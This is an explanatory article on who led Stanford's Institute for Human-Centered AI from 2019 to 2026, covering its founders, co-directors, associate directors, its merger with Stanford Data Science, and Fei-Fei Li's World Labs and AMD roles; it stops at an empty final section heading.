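# Who leads Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI: directors, executive directors and changes from 2019 to 2026

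## The institute, its founders and its leadership posts

James Landay, a computer scientist, directs the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (Stanford HAI), and Russell Wald, its executive director, runs its daily operations. Fei-Fei Li, who co-directed the institute for most of its history, holds the title of founding director and advises Stanford's president on AI.

Stanford HAI is a university-wide institute for AI research, education and policy. Four professors founded it in 2019, and it merged with the Stanford Data Science initiative in May 2026. Much of its work is funding other people's research. It had given out $60 million in grants by the time of the merger, according to Stanford HAI's *Stanford Merges AI and Data Science Efforts Under Single Institute* (2026). Its research centers include the Center for Research on Foundation Models, which tests large AI models and grades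 their makers on how much they disclose, and the Digital Economy Lab, which studies how AI affects jobs and productivity.

Outside the university, the institute is best known for the AI Index and the Congressional Boot Camp on AI. The AI Index is an annual report of statistics on AI research, technical performance, the economy, policy and public opinion. It first appeared in 2017, two years before the institute existed. The Boot Camp is a three-day course in which Stanford researchers teach congressional aides how AI works. The founders planned the first one for the summer of 2019, but Stanford HAI's *About* page dates the launch to 2022.

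The institute's leaders matter to AI policy because they do much of its advocacy themselves. Li and her fellow co-director, John Etchemendy, called for a national AI research resource, which would provide public computing power and data to academics and nonprofits that cannot afford what large companies have. According to Stanford HAI (2024), the institute's leaders organized universities and technology companies behind the idea in 2020 and wrote a blueprint in 2021. Four senators introduced a bill for it, the CREATE AI Act, in 2023, and the National Science Foundation began a pilot in 2024. Li also met President Biden in 2023 and addressed the United Nations Security Council in December 2024.

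It is harder to say how much of this the institute caused. Stanford HAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) credits the institute with having "envisioned and championed" the bill, which is the institute's own judgment of its influence. The Stanford Daily's *At five years old, Institute for Human-Centered AI looks to the future* (2024) went further and counted the bill's passage among the institute's successes, but the annual report, published three months later, still described the research resource as a proposal.

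### How four professors founded it

Li and Etchemendy described the founding in Stanford HAI's *Opening the Gate* (2019). In the summer of 2016, Li told Etchemendy, then Stanford's provost, that the people building AI nearly all came from mathematics, computer science and engineering, that few of them were women or members of underrepresented groups, and that the humanities and social sciences ought to shape the technology too. In 2017 she took the idea to Marc Tessier-Lavigne, the university's new president, and brought in Landay and Christopher Manning, both professors of computer science, to develop it. When Etchemendy stepped down as provost that year, she asked him to direct the project with her. Professors Russ Altman, Susan Athey, Surya Ganguli and Rob Reich then joined.

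Two donors, the philanthropist Bob King and the Stanford trustee Steve Denning, also hosted a series of dinners on what the university might set up, Jonathan Levin told Stanford HAI. Levin was then dean of the business school and is now Stanford's president. At the same time, the university was asking faculty, students and staff for ideas in a long-range planning exercise. The institute was the first initiative to come out of that exercise, Amy Adams reported in the launch announcement, *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. The institute formally launched on March 18, 2019, at a symposium where Bill Gates and California's governor, Gavin Newsom, spoke. It started with 200 participating faculty and planned to hire at least 20 more.

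Li's field is computer vision, the part of AI that deals with images. She created ImageNet, a large database of labeled pictures that many researchers credit with setting off modern deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks on large amounts of data. According to the biography on Stanford HAI's *Fei-Fei Li* page, she directed the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) from 2013 to 2018 and was on sabbatical at Google from January 2017 to September 2018, as a vice president and as chief scientist of AI at Google Cloud. Those dates mean she still directed SAIL for at least part of her time at Google. Her university and company work overlapped again after she co-founded the company World Labs in 2024.

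Etchemendy knew how to get things done at Stanford. He became provost, the second-ranking post in the administration, on September 1, 2000 (Stanford Magazine, *For Provost, a Logical Choice*, 2000), and served until 2017, longer than anyone before him. Before becoming provost, he chaired the philosophy department and directed Stanford's Center for the Study of Language and Information. He trained as a philosopher and logician. His book *The Concept of Logical Consequence* is about what it means for one statement to follow from others, and his *Language, Proof and Logic* is a widely used introductory textbook.

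Landay works on human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers and how to design machines that suit them. In the 1990s he built SILK, a program that let designers sketch a screen layout by hand and then try it out as if it worked. His later UbiFit project used a pager-sized sensor and a phone display to track exercise, some years before the Fitbit. He directed a research lab for Intel in Seattle from 2003 to 2006, taught at the University of Washington and came to Stanford in 2014. According to the profile Stanford HAI's *James Landay* (2024), he insisted that the institute's name include "human-centered," a term he borrowed from his own field. He has since tried to define the term more strictly, so that a project, even one on a worthy subject such as health, counts as human-centered only if its designers consider users, affected communities and society at large from the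 outset.

Manning is a professor of linguistics and computer science who works on natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with human language. According to the Stanford NLP Group's *Christopher Manning* page, he was among the pioneers of applying neural networks to the field from 2010. He also directed SAIL after Li's time there.

Accounts of who founded the institute differ. In a January 2025 press release, Stanford HAI introduced Etchemendy, Landay and Li as its "Co-Founders and Co-Directors" and left out Manning, most likely because he was never a co-director. The institute's fifth-anniversary article in 2024 and its merger announcement in 2026 each name all four, and Manning's biography calls him a co-founder.

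### The first faculty list

Three days after the launch, the institute was criticized on the same point Li had raised in her driveway. Chad Loder, a cybersecurity executive, noticed that none of the faculty listed on its website was Black. Gizmodo's *Stanford's New Institute to Ensure AI Is 'Representative of Humanity'* counted 72 white men among 114 people, or 63 percent. After Gizmodo's reporter asked Stanford about this, the institute added Juliana Bidadanure, an assistant professor of philosophy who had spoken at the opening, to the page. Quartz's *Stanford's new AI institute is inadvertently showcasing one of tech's biggest problems* found that more than 100 of the 121 people on its list appeared to be white and that most were men. The figures are rough, because both outlets sorted people at least partly by how they looked and the page changed while they were counting, but both found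 a group that was mostly white and male.

The institute conceded the point, telling Gizmodo that "we are not where we should be" and that diversity was a top priority in hiring 20 new faculty and awarding seed grants. A spokesperson told Quartz that the problem would take years to fix and that women made up 30 percent of the leadership team. Two of the eight professors Stanford named as co-directors and associate directors at the launch, Li and Athey, were women. That is 25 percent, so the spokesperson was presumably counting some staff as well.

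Kristian Lum, a statistician at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group who studies algorithmic bias, told the Guardian (Levin 2019, *'Bias deep inside the code'*) that such an oversight made her worry that the institute's other stated values were "empty PR spin." Her objection has some force because the institute had presented the diversity of its people as one reason for it to exist. However, the list included only existing Stanford professors who had signed up, and a new institute could not change the make-up of the university's faculty in its first week.

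### Who holds which post, and what each one decides

Stanford HAI is outside the university's seven schools and reports to the vice provost and dean of research. The rules for such institutes date from 1982, and Stanford University's *Establishing and Managing Independent Laboratories, Institutes and Centers* (1982) sets out the version in force since 2007. An independent institute may not admit students or grant degrees. The vice provost reviews it periodically and can close it, restructure it or let it continue. Its director must be a tenured professor, so a career administrator or industry executive would need to get tenure at Stanford before taking the post.

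The **director** is therefore always a professor with another job. Landay keeps his chair in computer science, and while he was a co-director he oversaw the institute's research grants and continued his own projects on health, education and buildings. No published rule sets how much of a director's time goes to the institute. Under the Stanford Faculty Handbook, the director defines the work of each center fellow (a researcher whom the institute appoints for a specific program) and recommends candidates after consulting the senior fellows. The provost controls the number of faculty positions and reviews the choice. When several people share the directorship, each is a co-director, as Li and Etchemendy were at the start. For a time there was also a **vice director**, a faculty deputy to the co-directors, and Landay held that title before he became a co-director.

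The director's full title is Denning Director, or Denning Co-Director when the post is shared. It is named for Steven Denning, who built up the investment firm General Atlantic and chaired Stanford's board of trustees, and his wife, Roberta Bowman Denning, who is now a trustee. The couple gave the institute foundational support, according to Stanford News' *Visionary philanthropist Steven Denning has died* (2026), and Stanford lists the directorship among its endowed positions. Steven Denning, who was also vice chair of the institute's advisory council, died on April 27, 2026, a week before Stanford announced the merger.

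**Associate directors** are professors who help set the institute's direction while keeping their department posts. In November 2023 the institute appointed three, from law, music and political science, to three-year terms (Stanford HAI, 2023). The work is part-time, and the institute described it as hours each quarter spent on strategy, leading events and talking to journalists and policymakers. The institute launched with six associate directors, including Landay and Manning. In November 2026 Stanford HAI's *People of HAI* page listed twelve. Individual entries on the same page still gave the title to Manning, Ganguli and the law professor Julian Nyarko, who were not among the twelve, so a single web page is not a reliable way to date a change of office.

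The **executive director** is the institute's most senior staff member. According to Wald's conference biography, Singapore FinTech Festival's *Russell Wald*, he oversees research, education, finance, administration, communications, industry programs and policy work. He also works with the faculty leaders on strategy. Stanford lists no professorship for him, so this is the only leadership post whose holder does not also have a faculty career. The institute earlier called its top staff member the **deputy director**. Mike Sellitto had that title in 2019, when Reich circulated advertisements for the institute's first heads of policy, research, education and corporate engagement. The head of research was to report to the co-directors, not to Sellitto, and have a budget starting at several million dollars a year. The deputy director's role seems to have grown by 2023, when Wald took the post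 and oversaw research among other activities.

A **senior fellow** has a formal faculty appointment at the institute, but the title itself carries no management duties. Stanford allows only five of its policy institutes, including HAI, to make such appointments. Most senior fellows are professors who do enough work for the institute to justify a joint appointment with their department. The handbook also allows senior fellows to be appointed solely at an institute. They are faculty members but cannot earn tenure through that appointment. People often become senior fellows when they leave a management post. Athey, one of the first associate directors, became a senior fellow in 2025, and Etchemendy is one now.

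In Stanford HAI's *Why Stanford Is Restructuring For AI's Next Era* (2026), John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford who now co-chairs the **advisory council** with Li, said its job is to offer an outside view and help find and secure resources. Its first chair was Reid Hoffman, of the venture capital firm Greylock Partners. The sixteen other members in 2019 included Jeff Dean of Google, Eric Schmidt of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and Eric Horvitz and Kevin Scott of Microsoft. Several members were also donors. Jerry Yang and Ram Shriram both sat on the first council, and Stanford University's *Stanford Institute For Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists endowed positions that include, besides the Denning directorship, a professorship named for Yang and his wife, Akiko Yamazaki, and two fellowships named for Shriram and his wife, Vijay. One of the institute's main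 grant programs, the Hoffman-Yee grants, bears Hoffman's name. Council members did not run the institute or have a formal say over research or appointments, but their seats gave some of the institute's funders, and senior people at companies it studies, a regular chance to advise its directors.

Li's current titles are advisory. She advises the institute as co-chair of the council, and she is also special advisor on AI to President Levin, a separate, university-wide role that covers research, partnerships, education and student careers. "Founding director" refers to her role in 2019. The institute's leadership list places Landay and Wald under management and Li under the council.

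## How the faculty leadership changed, according to Stanford's own records

Stanford HAI had two co-directors when it opened in 2019, three by the summer of 2024 and one director, James Landay, by March 2026. Stanford announced the 2026 merger and some of the associate directors' appointments, but Landay's promotions mostly appear as new titles on its websites, so their dates are approximate.

### From two co-directors to one director

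Li and Etchemendy led the institute from its launch, as HIT Consultant (2019) reported the next day. Landay was at first one of the six associate directors and later became vice director, on a date that Stanford does not seem to have published. The Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute, another Stanford body to which Landay belongs, still listed him as vice director on its *James A Landay* page in March 2026, more than a year and a half after he had been promoted.

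By July 30, 2024, Stanford HAI was calling Landay co-director, in a note on his comments about a California AI safety bill, and it used the same title in a profile of him two weeks later. But its *Leadership* page still listed him as acting co-director on February 22, 2025, alongside Li and Etchemendy. Either the institute's writers had been leaving out "acting" or the page was out of date. Li was on leave from her department at the time, and Landay may have been covering some of her work, but she remained co-director.

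Li, Landay and Etchemendy all signed the opening letter of Stanford HAI's annual report for 2024–25 as Denning Co-Directors, with the word "acting" no longer used. The report covers events as late as September 2025, so it came out that autumn or later. It also shows that Landay already did much of the institute's work abroad. In 2025 he attended the World Economic Forum in Davos, gave a keynote at a finance conference in South Korea and taught in courses for executives in Abu Dhabi and Singapore. Li gave the keynote at the AI Action Summit in Paris.

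Landay became sole director a few months later, apparently without an announcement. Stanford HAI called him co-director in news items dated December 30, 2025 and January 23, 2026. By March 10 he was listed online as Denning Director, and he was described as the institute's director in an item dated April 2. The change most likely happened between late January and early March. The March date is more certain than the January one, because a website may keep an old title for months but is unlikely to show a new one early.

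Etchemendy and Li had also given up their co-directorships before the merger. Stanford HAI's website listed Etchemendy as a senior fellow on April 29, five days before Stanford announced the merger. In the announcement, Stanford HAI wrote that Li would "retain" the title of founding director, which implies that she already had it. It also described Landay as "continuing" as Denning Director, but introduced him as "newly appointed" in an interview published the same day. Both descriptions could be accurate if he had been running the old institute for some weeks and was new only as head of the merged one.

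Stanford has said little about why one director replaced three. In the interview, Landay said the university had to rethink how it organizes, collaborates and leads, but he did not connect this to the number of directors.

### The Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory joins the institute

Before the merger, in February 2025, the Stanford Artificial Intelligence Laboratory (SAIL) became a joint laboratory of the Computer Science Department and Stanford HAI. The computer scientist John McCarthy had founded SAIL in 1963. According to Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin Named Director of Stanford Artificial Intelligence Lab (SAIL)* (2025), Carlos Guestrin, a professor of computer science, succeeded Christopher Manning as the lab's director at the same time. Stanford AI Lab (2025) gives Manning's term as 2018 to 2025.

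Guestrin, a machine learning researcher, had worked at both universities and companies. He founded Turi, which made a platform for building AI applications, and led Apple's machine learning team. He has a Stanford doctorate and is a senior fellow of HAI, but not one of its associate directors.

Guestrin described the new arrangement in Stanford HAI's *Carlos Guestrin to Lead Stanford AI Lab* (2025). The Stanford AI Lab (SAIL) would become a center within the institute, like the Center for Research on Foundation Models or the Digital Economy Lab, but would still set its own research and education goals. The institute would help it with communications, events and fundraising. Guestrin did not think this was a big change. More than 40 of the lab's core faculty already took part in the institute or had received funding from it, and Li and Manning had come to the institute from SAIL.

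Landay gave a more ambitious reason, saying that AI and human-centered AI should not be separate fields and that bringing the lab in would speed up research while keeping it responsible. If SAIL sets its own goals, though, the institute's director can influence the lab's research mainly through persuasion and grants. The institute's clearest early gain was in industry funding. According to its annual report, three corporate members joined its affiliate program through the collaboration.

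### The merger with Stanford Data Science

On May 4, 2026, Stanford announced that it was combining Stanford HAI with Stanford Data Science under the Stanford HAI name, with Landay in charge. The three co-directors had written at least several months earlier, in the annual report for 2024–25, that they expected the merger in the coming year. They called it the most significant structural change since the institute's founding.

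Stanford created Stanford Data Science in 2018, a year before Stanford HAI, to support research that depends on large datasets. It placed the unit in the office of the vice provost and dean of research, David Studdert. Stanford HAI reports to the same office, so the merger did not require any school or department to give up a unit.

The initiative had changed directors a year earlier, when Emmanuel Candès, a mathematician and statistician, stepped down on March 31, 2025, after seven years. Stanford University's *Guido W. Imbens named director of Stanford Data Science* (2025) described his departure as a long-planned return to full-time research. Guido Imbens, an economist who had led the initiative's Causal Science Center for five years, took over the next day. He had shared the 2021 Nobel prize in economics for methods of working out cause and effect from data that do not come from experiments.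 When he was appointed, Imbens did not mention a merger but spoke of expanding the initiative's research community and taking its work into policy.

Imbens held the post for about a year. He led the transition team with Landay and Li, then returned to teaching and research early in 2026, before the announcement. In June, Stanford HAI's *Guido Imbens* page listed him as a faculty member with no leadership position in the institute. Candès had already chosen to go back to research, so the merger left no former head of data science competing with Landay for the directorship.

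Of the two organizations, Stanford HAI contributed a network of more than 400 scholars, a corporate affiliates program, policy work, the AI Index, and grant programs that had paid out $60 million since 2019.

President Levin called the merged institute "the front door for AI at Stanford." Stanford Data Science contributed Marlowe, the university's first supercomputer built on graphics processors, which researchers use to train AI models. Stanford Data Science also ran fellowships for young researchers, including a program for 30 doctoral students a year from all seven of Stanford's schools. Its five research centers covered fields such as astrophysics, neuroscience, sustainability and causal science.

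SAIL had kept its name, its own director and control of its research when it joined the institute. Stanford Data Science gave up its name and separate directorship, although its founder became one of the institute's associate directors.

#### The reasons its leaders gave

Landay's main argument was that AI was changing people's lives faster than he and his colleagues had foreseen when they founded the institute, although they had expected it to matter a great deal. He said this left much less time to shape the technology for the public good, and that the university could not keep up by adding a few more initiatives.

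He also argued that research had changed, and that improving health care or studying how the cosmos formed now requires large datasets, some of them sensitive, and enough computing power to apply AI to them. Landay wanted professors and students to work with research engineers, data scientists, designers and program managers in teams of 20 to 30 people, an approach he called "team science at scale." By his count, a traditional laboratory has about five people. In December 2025, institute leaders Landay, Li, Etchemendy and Imbens had helped write a submission asking the White House science office to support team science in universities.

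Li said some of the most important advances in AI had depended on datasets, tests and software that anyone could use, and that universities had to keep producing them. She said universities also needed new infrastructure to do serious AI research. Landay said nobody can judge whether an AI system is safe without knowing what is in it, and he promised that the institute would publish its code, data, models and courses. Hennessy said the institute could become one of the university's most important initiatives ever because it would affect every school.

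This account comes entirely from the university. Each of the three was taking a post in the merged institute, and the institute published the interview. None of them discussed what the merger would cost or what either organization might lose.

The argument about computing is the most convincing, because the institute's accounts support it. In 2024–25, Stanford HAI spent about $5.7 million on its main research grants, and only $373,050 of that was cloud computing credit, which researchers use to rent machines from companies. The merged institute has a large machine of its own, Marlowe. The argument about speed is weaker, because it gives a reason to act soon but not a reason to prefer a merger to closer cooperation. The merger also took time, since Imbens, Landay and Li had to spend part of the preceding year planning it.

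#### New posts for Li, Hennessy, Candès and Etchemendy

Li moved from running the institute to advisory roles, as Levin's special advisor on AI and co-chair of the advisory council, and remained a senior fellow. The interview calls her Levin's "senior advisor," but the announcement and its headline summary both use "special."

Li said her work for Levin was to help Stanford treat AI as a university-wide priority and to connect what its schools were doing. The job is broader than her old one, which covered a single institute, but it carries less formal authority, at least as Stanford described it. An advisor does not recommend appointments or decide how to spend a budget, so her influence will depend largely on how often Levin takes her advice.

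Hennessy became a special advisor to the institute in addition to co-chairing the council. He promised that the council would help secure resources, and a former university president with long experience of donors is an obvious choice for that work. This help is important because Stanford HAI depends mostly on donations. In 2024–25, gifts and other income made up $30.3 million of its $36.2 million income, while endowments provided $4.6 million and sponsored research $1.4 million.

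Candès became an associate director responsible for computing resources. He was already doing this work as faculty lead for Marlowe, a role he had kept after giving up the data science directorship. Etchemendy remained a senior fellow and adviser. Of the four founders, only Landay was still in the institute's top management.

### Associate directors, 2023 to 2026

The associate directors changed more often than the directors. On November 7, 2023, Stanford HAI announced three associate directors: Julian Nyarko, who uses computational methods to study contracts; Ge Wang, who designs musical software and founded the Stanford Laptop Orchestra; and Amy Zegart, a political scientist who studies intelligence agencies.

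They replaced the English professor Michele Elam, the law professor Daniel Ho and the political scientist Rob Reich, who all became senior fellows. Elam had organized a symposium on AI and art. Ho's research had helped turn the national AI research resource from an idea into a proposal before Congress, and Reich had worked on teaching ethics to computer science students.

By February 22, 2025, there were seven associate directors. One was interim, but the page's layout makes it unclear whether that was Manning or Curtis Langlotz, a professor of radiology. The 2024–25 annual report lists the other six as associate directors and Langlotz as a senior fellow. By November 25, 2026, after the merger, there were twelve associate directors.

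| How the lists of February 2025 and November 2026 compare | Associate directors |
|---|---|
| On both lists | Russ Altman (bioengineering), Ge Wang (music), Amy Zegart (political science) |
| Returned after leaving in 2023 | Daniel Ho (law), Rob Reich (ethics of technology) |
| Came from Stanford Data Science | Emmanuel Candès (mathematics and statistics), Ramesh Johari (management science and engineering) |
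| Were already senior fellows of the institute | Erik Brynjolfsson (economics), Mykel Kochenderfer (aeronautics) |
| Other new names | Emma Brunskill (computer science), Chiara Sabatti (biomedical data science), Risa Wechsler (physics) |
| On the February 2025 list only | Surya Ganguli (applied physics), Curtis Langlotz (radiology), Christopher Manning (linguistics and computer science), Julian Nyarko (law) |

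Altman has served longest. He joined the founders before the launch, was most likely one of the original six associate directors, and appears on every later list. He teaches bioengineering, genetics and medicine as well as biomedical data science, so he already worked in both fields that the merger brought together. Wang and Zegart were still on the list in late November 2026, just after their three-year terms should have ended. The institute may have extended their terms or left the page out of date.

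Ho and Reich were out of the faculty leadership for at least two years. The annual report for 2024–25 still listed both only as senior fellows, along with Brynjolfsson, who directs the Digital Economy Lab, and Kochenderfer, who directs a laboratory for intelligent systems. All four must have become associate directors after that report, but Candès is the only one of the twelve associate directors whose appointment Stanford mentioned in the merger announcement.

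At least two of the twelve have clear ties to Stanford Data Science. Candès launched it, and Johari co-directs the Causal Science Center, which Imbens used to lead. Sabatti and Wechsler may have come through the initiative too. Sabatti is also a professor of statistics, and Wechsler directs an institute in astrophysics, a field the initiative works in. But neither lists a data science post among her titles, so the number of new leaders who came from the initiative could be anywhere from two to four or more.

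Two former associate directors have moved into university administration. Langlotz is now senior associate vice provost for research, and Elam is senior associate vice provost for undergraduate education, with responsibility for AI in higher education. Both remain senior fellows of the institute.

It is less clear whether Ganguli, Manning and Nyarko are still associate directors, since the November 2026 list omits them but their own entries still give that title. The list is probably right about Manning. Stanford HAI's biography of him was out of date in May 2026, when it still described him as director of SAIL, a post he had left fifteen months earlier. On his own website, which he last changed on June 28, 2026, Manning calls himself a co-founder and senior fellow of the institute, but not an associate director.

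The evidence on Nyarko is mixed. In March 2026, Stanford Law School's *Julian Nyarko* page listed him only as a senior fellow and co-chair of the school's AI initiative. A month later, Stanford HAI's *Julian Nyarko* page still listed him as an associate director as well. The law school may have left out a secondary title, so its page does not prove that he had stepped down. The only evidence on Ganguli is the contradiction between the list and his entry.

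## Fei-Fei Li's company work and her role at Stanford

In January 2024, Li and three other researchers founded World Labs, a startup that builds AI models of three-dimensional spaces. She was its chief executive until November 2026, when the chipmaker AMD bought the company and made her AMD's chief scientist. She has remained a Stanford professor throughout, and she was also a co-director of the institute for roughly the first two years after World Labs was founded.

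| Period | At Stanford | In business |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Goes on leave as a professor; remains co-director | Co-founds World Labs, which raises $230 million by September |
| 2025 | Remains co-director; co-leads a report on AI policy for California's governor | World Labs starts working with AMD and releases its first product |
| January to April 2026 | Gives up the co-directorship | World Labs reaches a reported value of $5 billion |
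| May to October 2026 | Takes up advisory posts; co-writes a policy brief on world models | World Labs buys a robotics startup and agrees to join AMD |
| November 2026 | Keeps the same Stanford titles | Becomes executive vice president and chief scientist of AMD |

### The leave that began in 2024

Press reports have described Li's leave as partial, part-time or temporary, and also as a leave of absence. The first three terms could describe the same arrangement, in which a professor gives up some duties for a time and keeps the rest. "Leave of absence" suggests she was away entirely, but she remained co-director and spoke for the institute in public.

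She seems to have given up teaching and other work in her department. 虎嗅网's *李飞飞把“还没做完的世界”，82亿卖给了苏姿丰* (2026), a Chinese article about the AMD deal, describes her asking in the spring of 2024 to stop teaching so that she could start a company. The timing is doubtful, because Contrary Research's *World Labs* dates the founding to January and the article gives no source. But Stanford's listings support the main point. Li kept the Sequoia professorship, an endowed chair in computer science, and did not resign as co-director of the institute, which still listed her in that role a year into the leave.

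Li needed leave to serve as chief executive because Stanford's long-standing policy on conflicts of commitment and interest bars professors on full-time active duty from having significant management responsibilities elsewhere. They may consult for outside organizations for up to 13 days a quarter, but those who want to run the companies they found have to take leave, move to a part-time appointment or resign. Professors must also report their outside interests to the university every year, and again whenever a new one might conflict with their Stanford work.

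It is unclear whether or when the leave ended. Li was still running World Labs in the summer of 2026 and went straight from there to a senior post at AMD, so under that policy she could not have returned to full-time duty in between. She may have extended the leave or reduced her appointment. Her title does not show whether she is still on leave, because professors keep their chairs during leave. She has now spent nearly three years in industry, compared with less than two during her earlier period at Google.

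### World Labs

Li founded World Labs with Justin Johnson, Ben Mildenhall and Christoph Lassner, whom the company describes as leaders in machine learning, computer vision and graphics. Johnson had been her doctoral student at Stanford. Mildenhall had helped invent neural radiance fields, a technique for reconstructing a 3D scene from ordinary photographs.

The company builds world models, which represent and predict a physical or simulated environment. Unlike language models, which learn mostly from text, world models learn from material such as video and can pick up, for example, how a ball bounces. Developers hope to use them to train robots and self-driving cars. World Labs' first product, Marble, released in November 2025, turns text, pictures, video or a rough 3D layout into a virtual space that stays the same as the user moves around in it. Its successor, Atlas, followed in September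 2026.

Li's work at World Labs is much closer to her university research than her job at Google Cloud was. In *From Words to Worlds*, she wrote that the same ambition had led her Stanford lab to spend a decade combining computer vision with robot learning and had led her and her co-founders to start the company. This overlap makes her well suited to run World Labs, but it also makes it harder to tell whether she is speaking as a Stanford scholar or as an executive.

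The essay is an example. Stanford HAI included a version published in *TIME* in December 2025 in its list of media mentions and credited it to HAI's co-director. Radical Ventures, a venture capital firm that had invested in World Labs, published an extract under Li's name, titled *Building Spatially Intelligent AI*, and called the piece her manifesto. The firm also introduced Li as one of its scientific partners, so she had a role at both World Labs and one of its investors.

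World Labs had raised $230 million by September 2024 and roughly $1 billion by the time AMD bought it. Its investors included the chipmakers Nvidia, Intel and AMD and the software companies Adobe, Autodesk and Salesforce. AMD had invested twice before the purchase, according to its *Investing in World Labs*. The two companies had also worked together since 2025 to train World Labs' models on AMD chips and run them more efficiently.

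### The sale to AMD

On September 28, 2026, World Labs (2026) announced that it had signed an agreement to join AMD and expected the deal to close by the end of the year. The announcement didn't include a price, but *AMD acquires startup cofounded by ‘godmother of AI’ Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) put it at $8.2 billion, all in AMD stock. According to 虎嗅网, investors had valued the company at $5 billion in February, so the price was more than 60 percent higher.

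Li gave her reasons in a blog post, probably the essay *To Seek a Newer World*, which she published the same day. *AMD buys firm founded by AI 'godmother' Fei-Fei Li* (Kitson, 2026) quoted her as wanting to scale up the work, reach more people and get "closer to the hardware." She also argued in a post on X that without hardware designed for it, AI would be inefficient, hard to expand and stuck in the digital world. The Chinese article gave a blunter explanation, that world models need more computing power than an independent startup could afford. The two explanations are compatible, since a chipmaker can supply computing power more cheaply than almost anyone else.

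AMD wanted World Labs' researchers. Gibson (2026), in *AMD to acquire World Labs to advance AI compute*, reported that the team would help AMD design hardware, software and systems around the needs of new models. Chips take years to design and models change within months, so a chipmaker has to guess what kind of computing its customers will want, and researchers who build new kinds of models can help with that.

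AMD announced on November 16 that it had completed its purchase of World Labs, according to EconoTimes' *AMD Completes World Labs Acquisition, Expanding Its AI Research Team* (2026). 凤凰网's *李飞飞正式加入AMD* (2026), a Chinese news report, implies that the deal closed on November 13, but that date is uncertain because the report also says the two companies worked together in 2015, nine years before World Labs existed. The same report says World Labs' owners received about 14.98 million AMD shares. Li co-founded World Labs and was almost certainly one of those owners, which would give her a personal stake in AMD's share price.

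Li now reports directly to Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, according to Evertiq's *AMD completes acquisition of World Labs* (2026). World Labs had said that Johnson and Mildenhall would continue to lead the research team with her. The team will keep developing its own models while advising AMD's engineers.

World Labs did not mention Stanford in its announcement, and Stanford does not seem to have commented on whether Li will keep her professorship or her advisory posts. A week after AMD announced the closing, the institute's website still listed her professorship and her seat on the advisory council. That is reasonable evidence that she had not resigned, but the institute has been slow to update other people's pages.

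The AMD job raises the same problem under Stanford's rules as the World Labs job, since an executive vice president is also a manager. It may also complicate her work advising Stanford's president on matters including AI partnerships, because AMD sells the kind of processor that universities need for AI research. She would have a conflict of interest if he asked her which company's chips to buy.

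### Whether her role at the institute shrank

Landay's appointment as acting co-director is the best evidence that Li was doing less at the institute well before she gave up her post. The institute already had two co-directors and would have had little need for an acting third unless one of them had cut back, and Li was the one on leave. But Stanford has not said whose work Landay took on, and he could have been relieving Etchemendy as well.

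Li remained co-director for longer than her leave might suggest. The Stanford Daily's *Meet Stanford’s most influential AI figures of 2025* (2026) called her co-director in January 2026, as did an institute news item on February 11. On March 2, the institute called her a co-founder instead. If the institute's descriptions were current, she stepped down between February 11 and March 2, which fits the period in which Landay became sole director.

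She also continued to write and speak for the institute. In February 2025 she argued in the *Financial Times* that AI needed a governance framework, and in May she warned that cuts to research funding and student visas would hurt the United States in technological competition with other countries. That October she, Etchemendy, Landay and Manning published an essay urging universities to pursue open research as company laboratories became more secretive. She headed one of those laboratories, World Labs, at the time, though it has since committed itself to "widely accessible open models" as part of AMD.

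Her largest policy project in these years was for California. In September 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed a bill to regulate the most powerful AI models and asked Li and other experts to advise the state on what to do instead. She led the work with Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended that AI developers disclose more about their safety practices, that the state set up a system for reporting incidents, and that the law protect whistleblowers.

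That September, Newsom signed SB 53, which contains versions of all three recommendations. The report clearly influenced the law, but The Stanford Daily slightly overstated this when it wrote that the law incorporated the report, since legislators had to turn the report's principles into rules. The report is weaker evidence about Li's position at Stanford, because the governor commissioned it, not the institute. It does show that she had time for demanding public work while she ran a company.

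Most of this shows how visible Li was, but a director also has to manage budgets, appointments and staff. An opinion article with four authors may take any one of them only a few hours. The most likely explanation is that from 2024 Li did less of the management and about as much public speaking and writing as before, and that her change of title in 2026 formalized an existing division of work.

### The policy brief on world models

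On July 27, 2026, the institute published a policy brief on world models, the technology that Li's company sells. The brief, *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* (2026), had nine authors, including Li, Wald and the professors Daniel Ho and Amy Zegart. In *Why Governing World Models Is AI's Next Big Policy Challenge* (2026), the institute promoted it as the first comprehensive study of how to govern world models and warned that policymakers were running out of time to get ahead of the technology.

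Two of the brief's arguments bear on Li's business interests. The first is that companies operating large fleets of machines could end up controlling the field. To learn how actions change the physical world, a model needs records of what a robot or vehicle did and what happened next, and developers cannot collect these from the web as they collect text. As a remedy, the brief called for federally funded research to produce public datasets. The second argument is that world models have military uses, because they make capable autonomous systems cheaper and so could help countries or groups with fewer resources. The brief therefore called early leadership in research, development and governance an urgent national security priority.

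World Labs stood to gain from both. Public data would help a startup more than a carmaker that already has millions of vehicles on the road, and companies can expect money and political support when a government treats their field as a security priority. The week before the brief appeared, World Labs had announced its purchase of SceniX, a startup that uses simulation to train robots. The day after the brief appeared, Li, Li and Casado (2026) discussed the purchase in *Fei-Fei Li on Spatial Intelligence and Robotics*, an interview published by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, another investor in World Labs. The second Li is Yunzhu Li, a co-founder of SceniX.

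SceniX's method is one way to address the data shortage that the brief describes. Developers make a virtual copy of a real place, train a robot in it and then put the robot to work in the real place. This method looks more attractive as policymakers worry more about the shortage.

None of this shows that Li shaped the brief to suit her company. The institute had been calling for public data and computing power since 2020, four years before World Labs existed, so it had its own reasons to recommend public datasets. Those datasets would also help World Labs' competitors. Li is listed as the last author, which often marks the senior researcher in computer science but can mark the smallest contribution in other fields, so the order is little help in working out what she wrote. When the institute later held a seminar on the brief, Stanford HAI's *World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era* listed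 Wald, two other staff members and the computer scientist Jiajun Wu as speakers, but not Li. Others may have done most of the work, or she may just have been busy.

Readers still need to know about her company to judge the brief for themselves. The reports that Stanford requires from its professors go to the university, not the public. In late November 2026, the institute's biography of Li covered her time at Google but left out World Labs and AMD. Event organizers have disclosed more. Webex's *3D & AI* introduced her as chief executive of World Labs and listed her Stanford posts in the same biography.

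## Executive directors, policy staff and moves to AI companies

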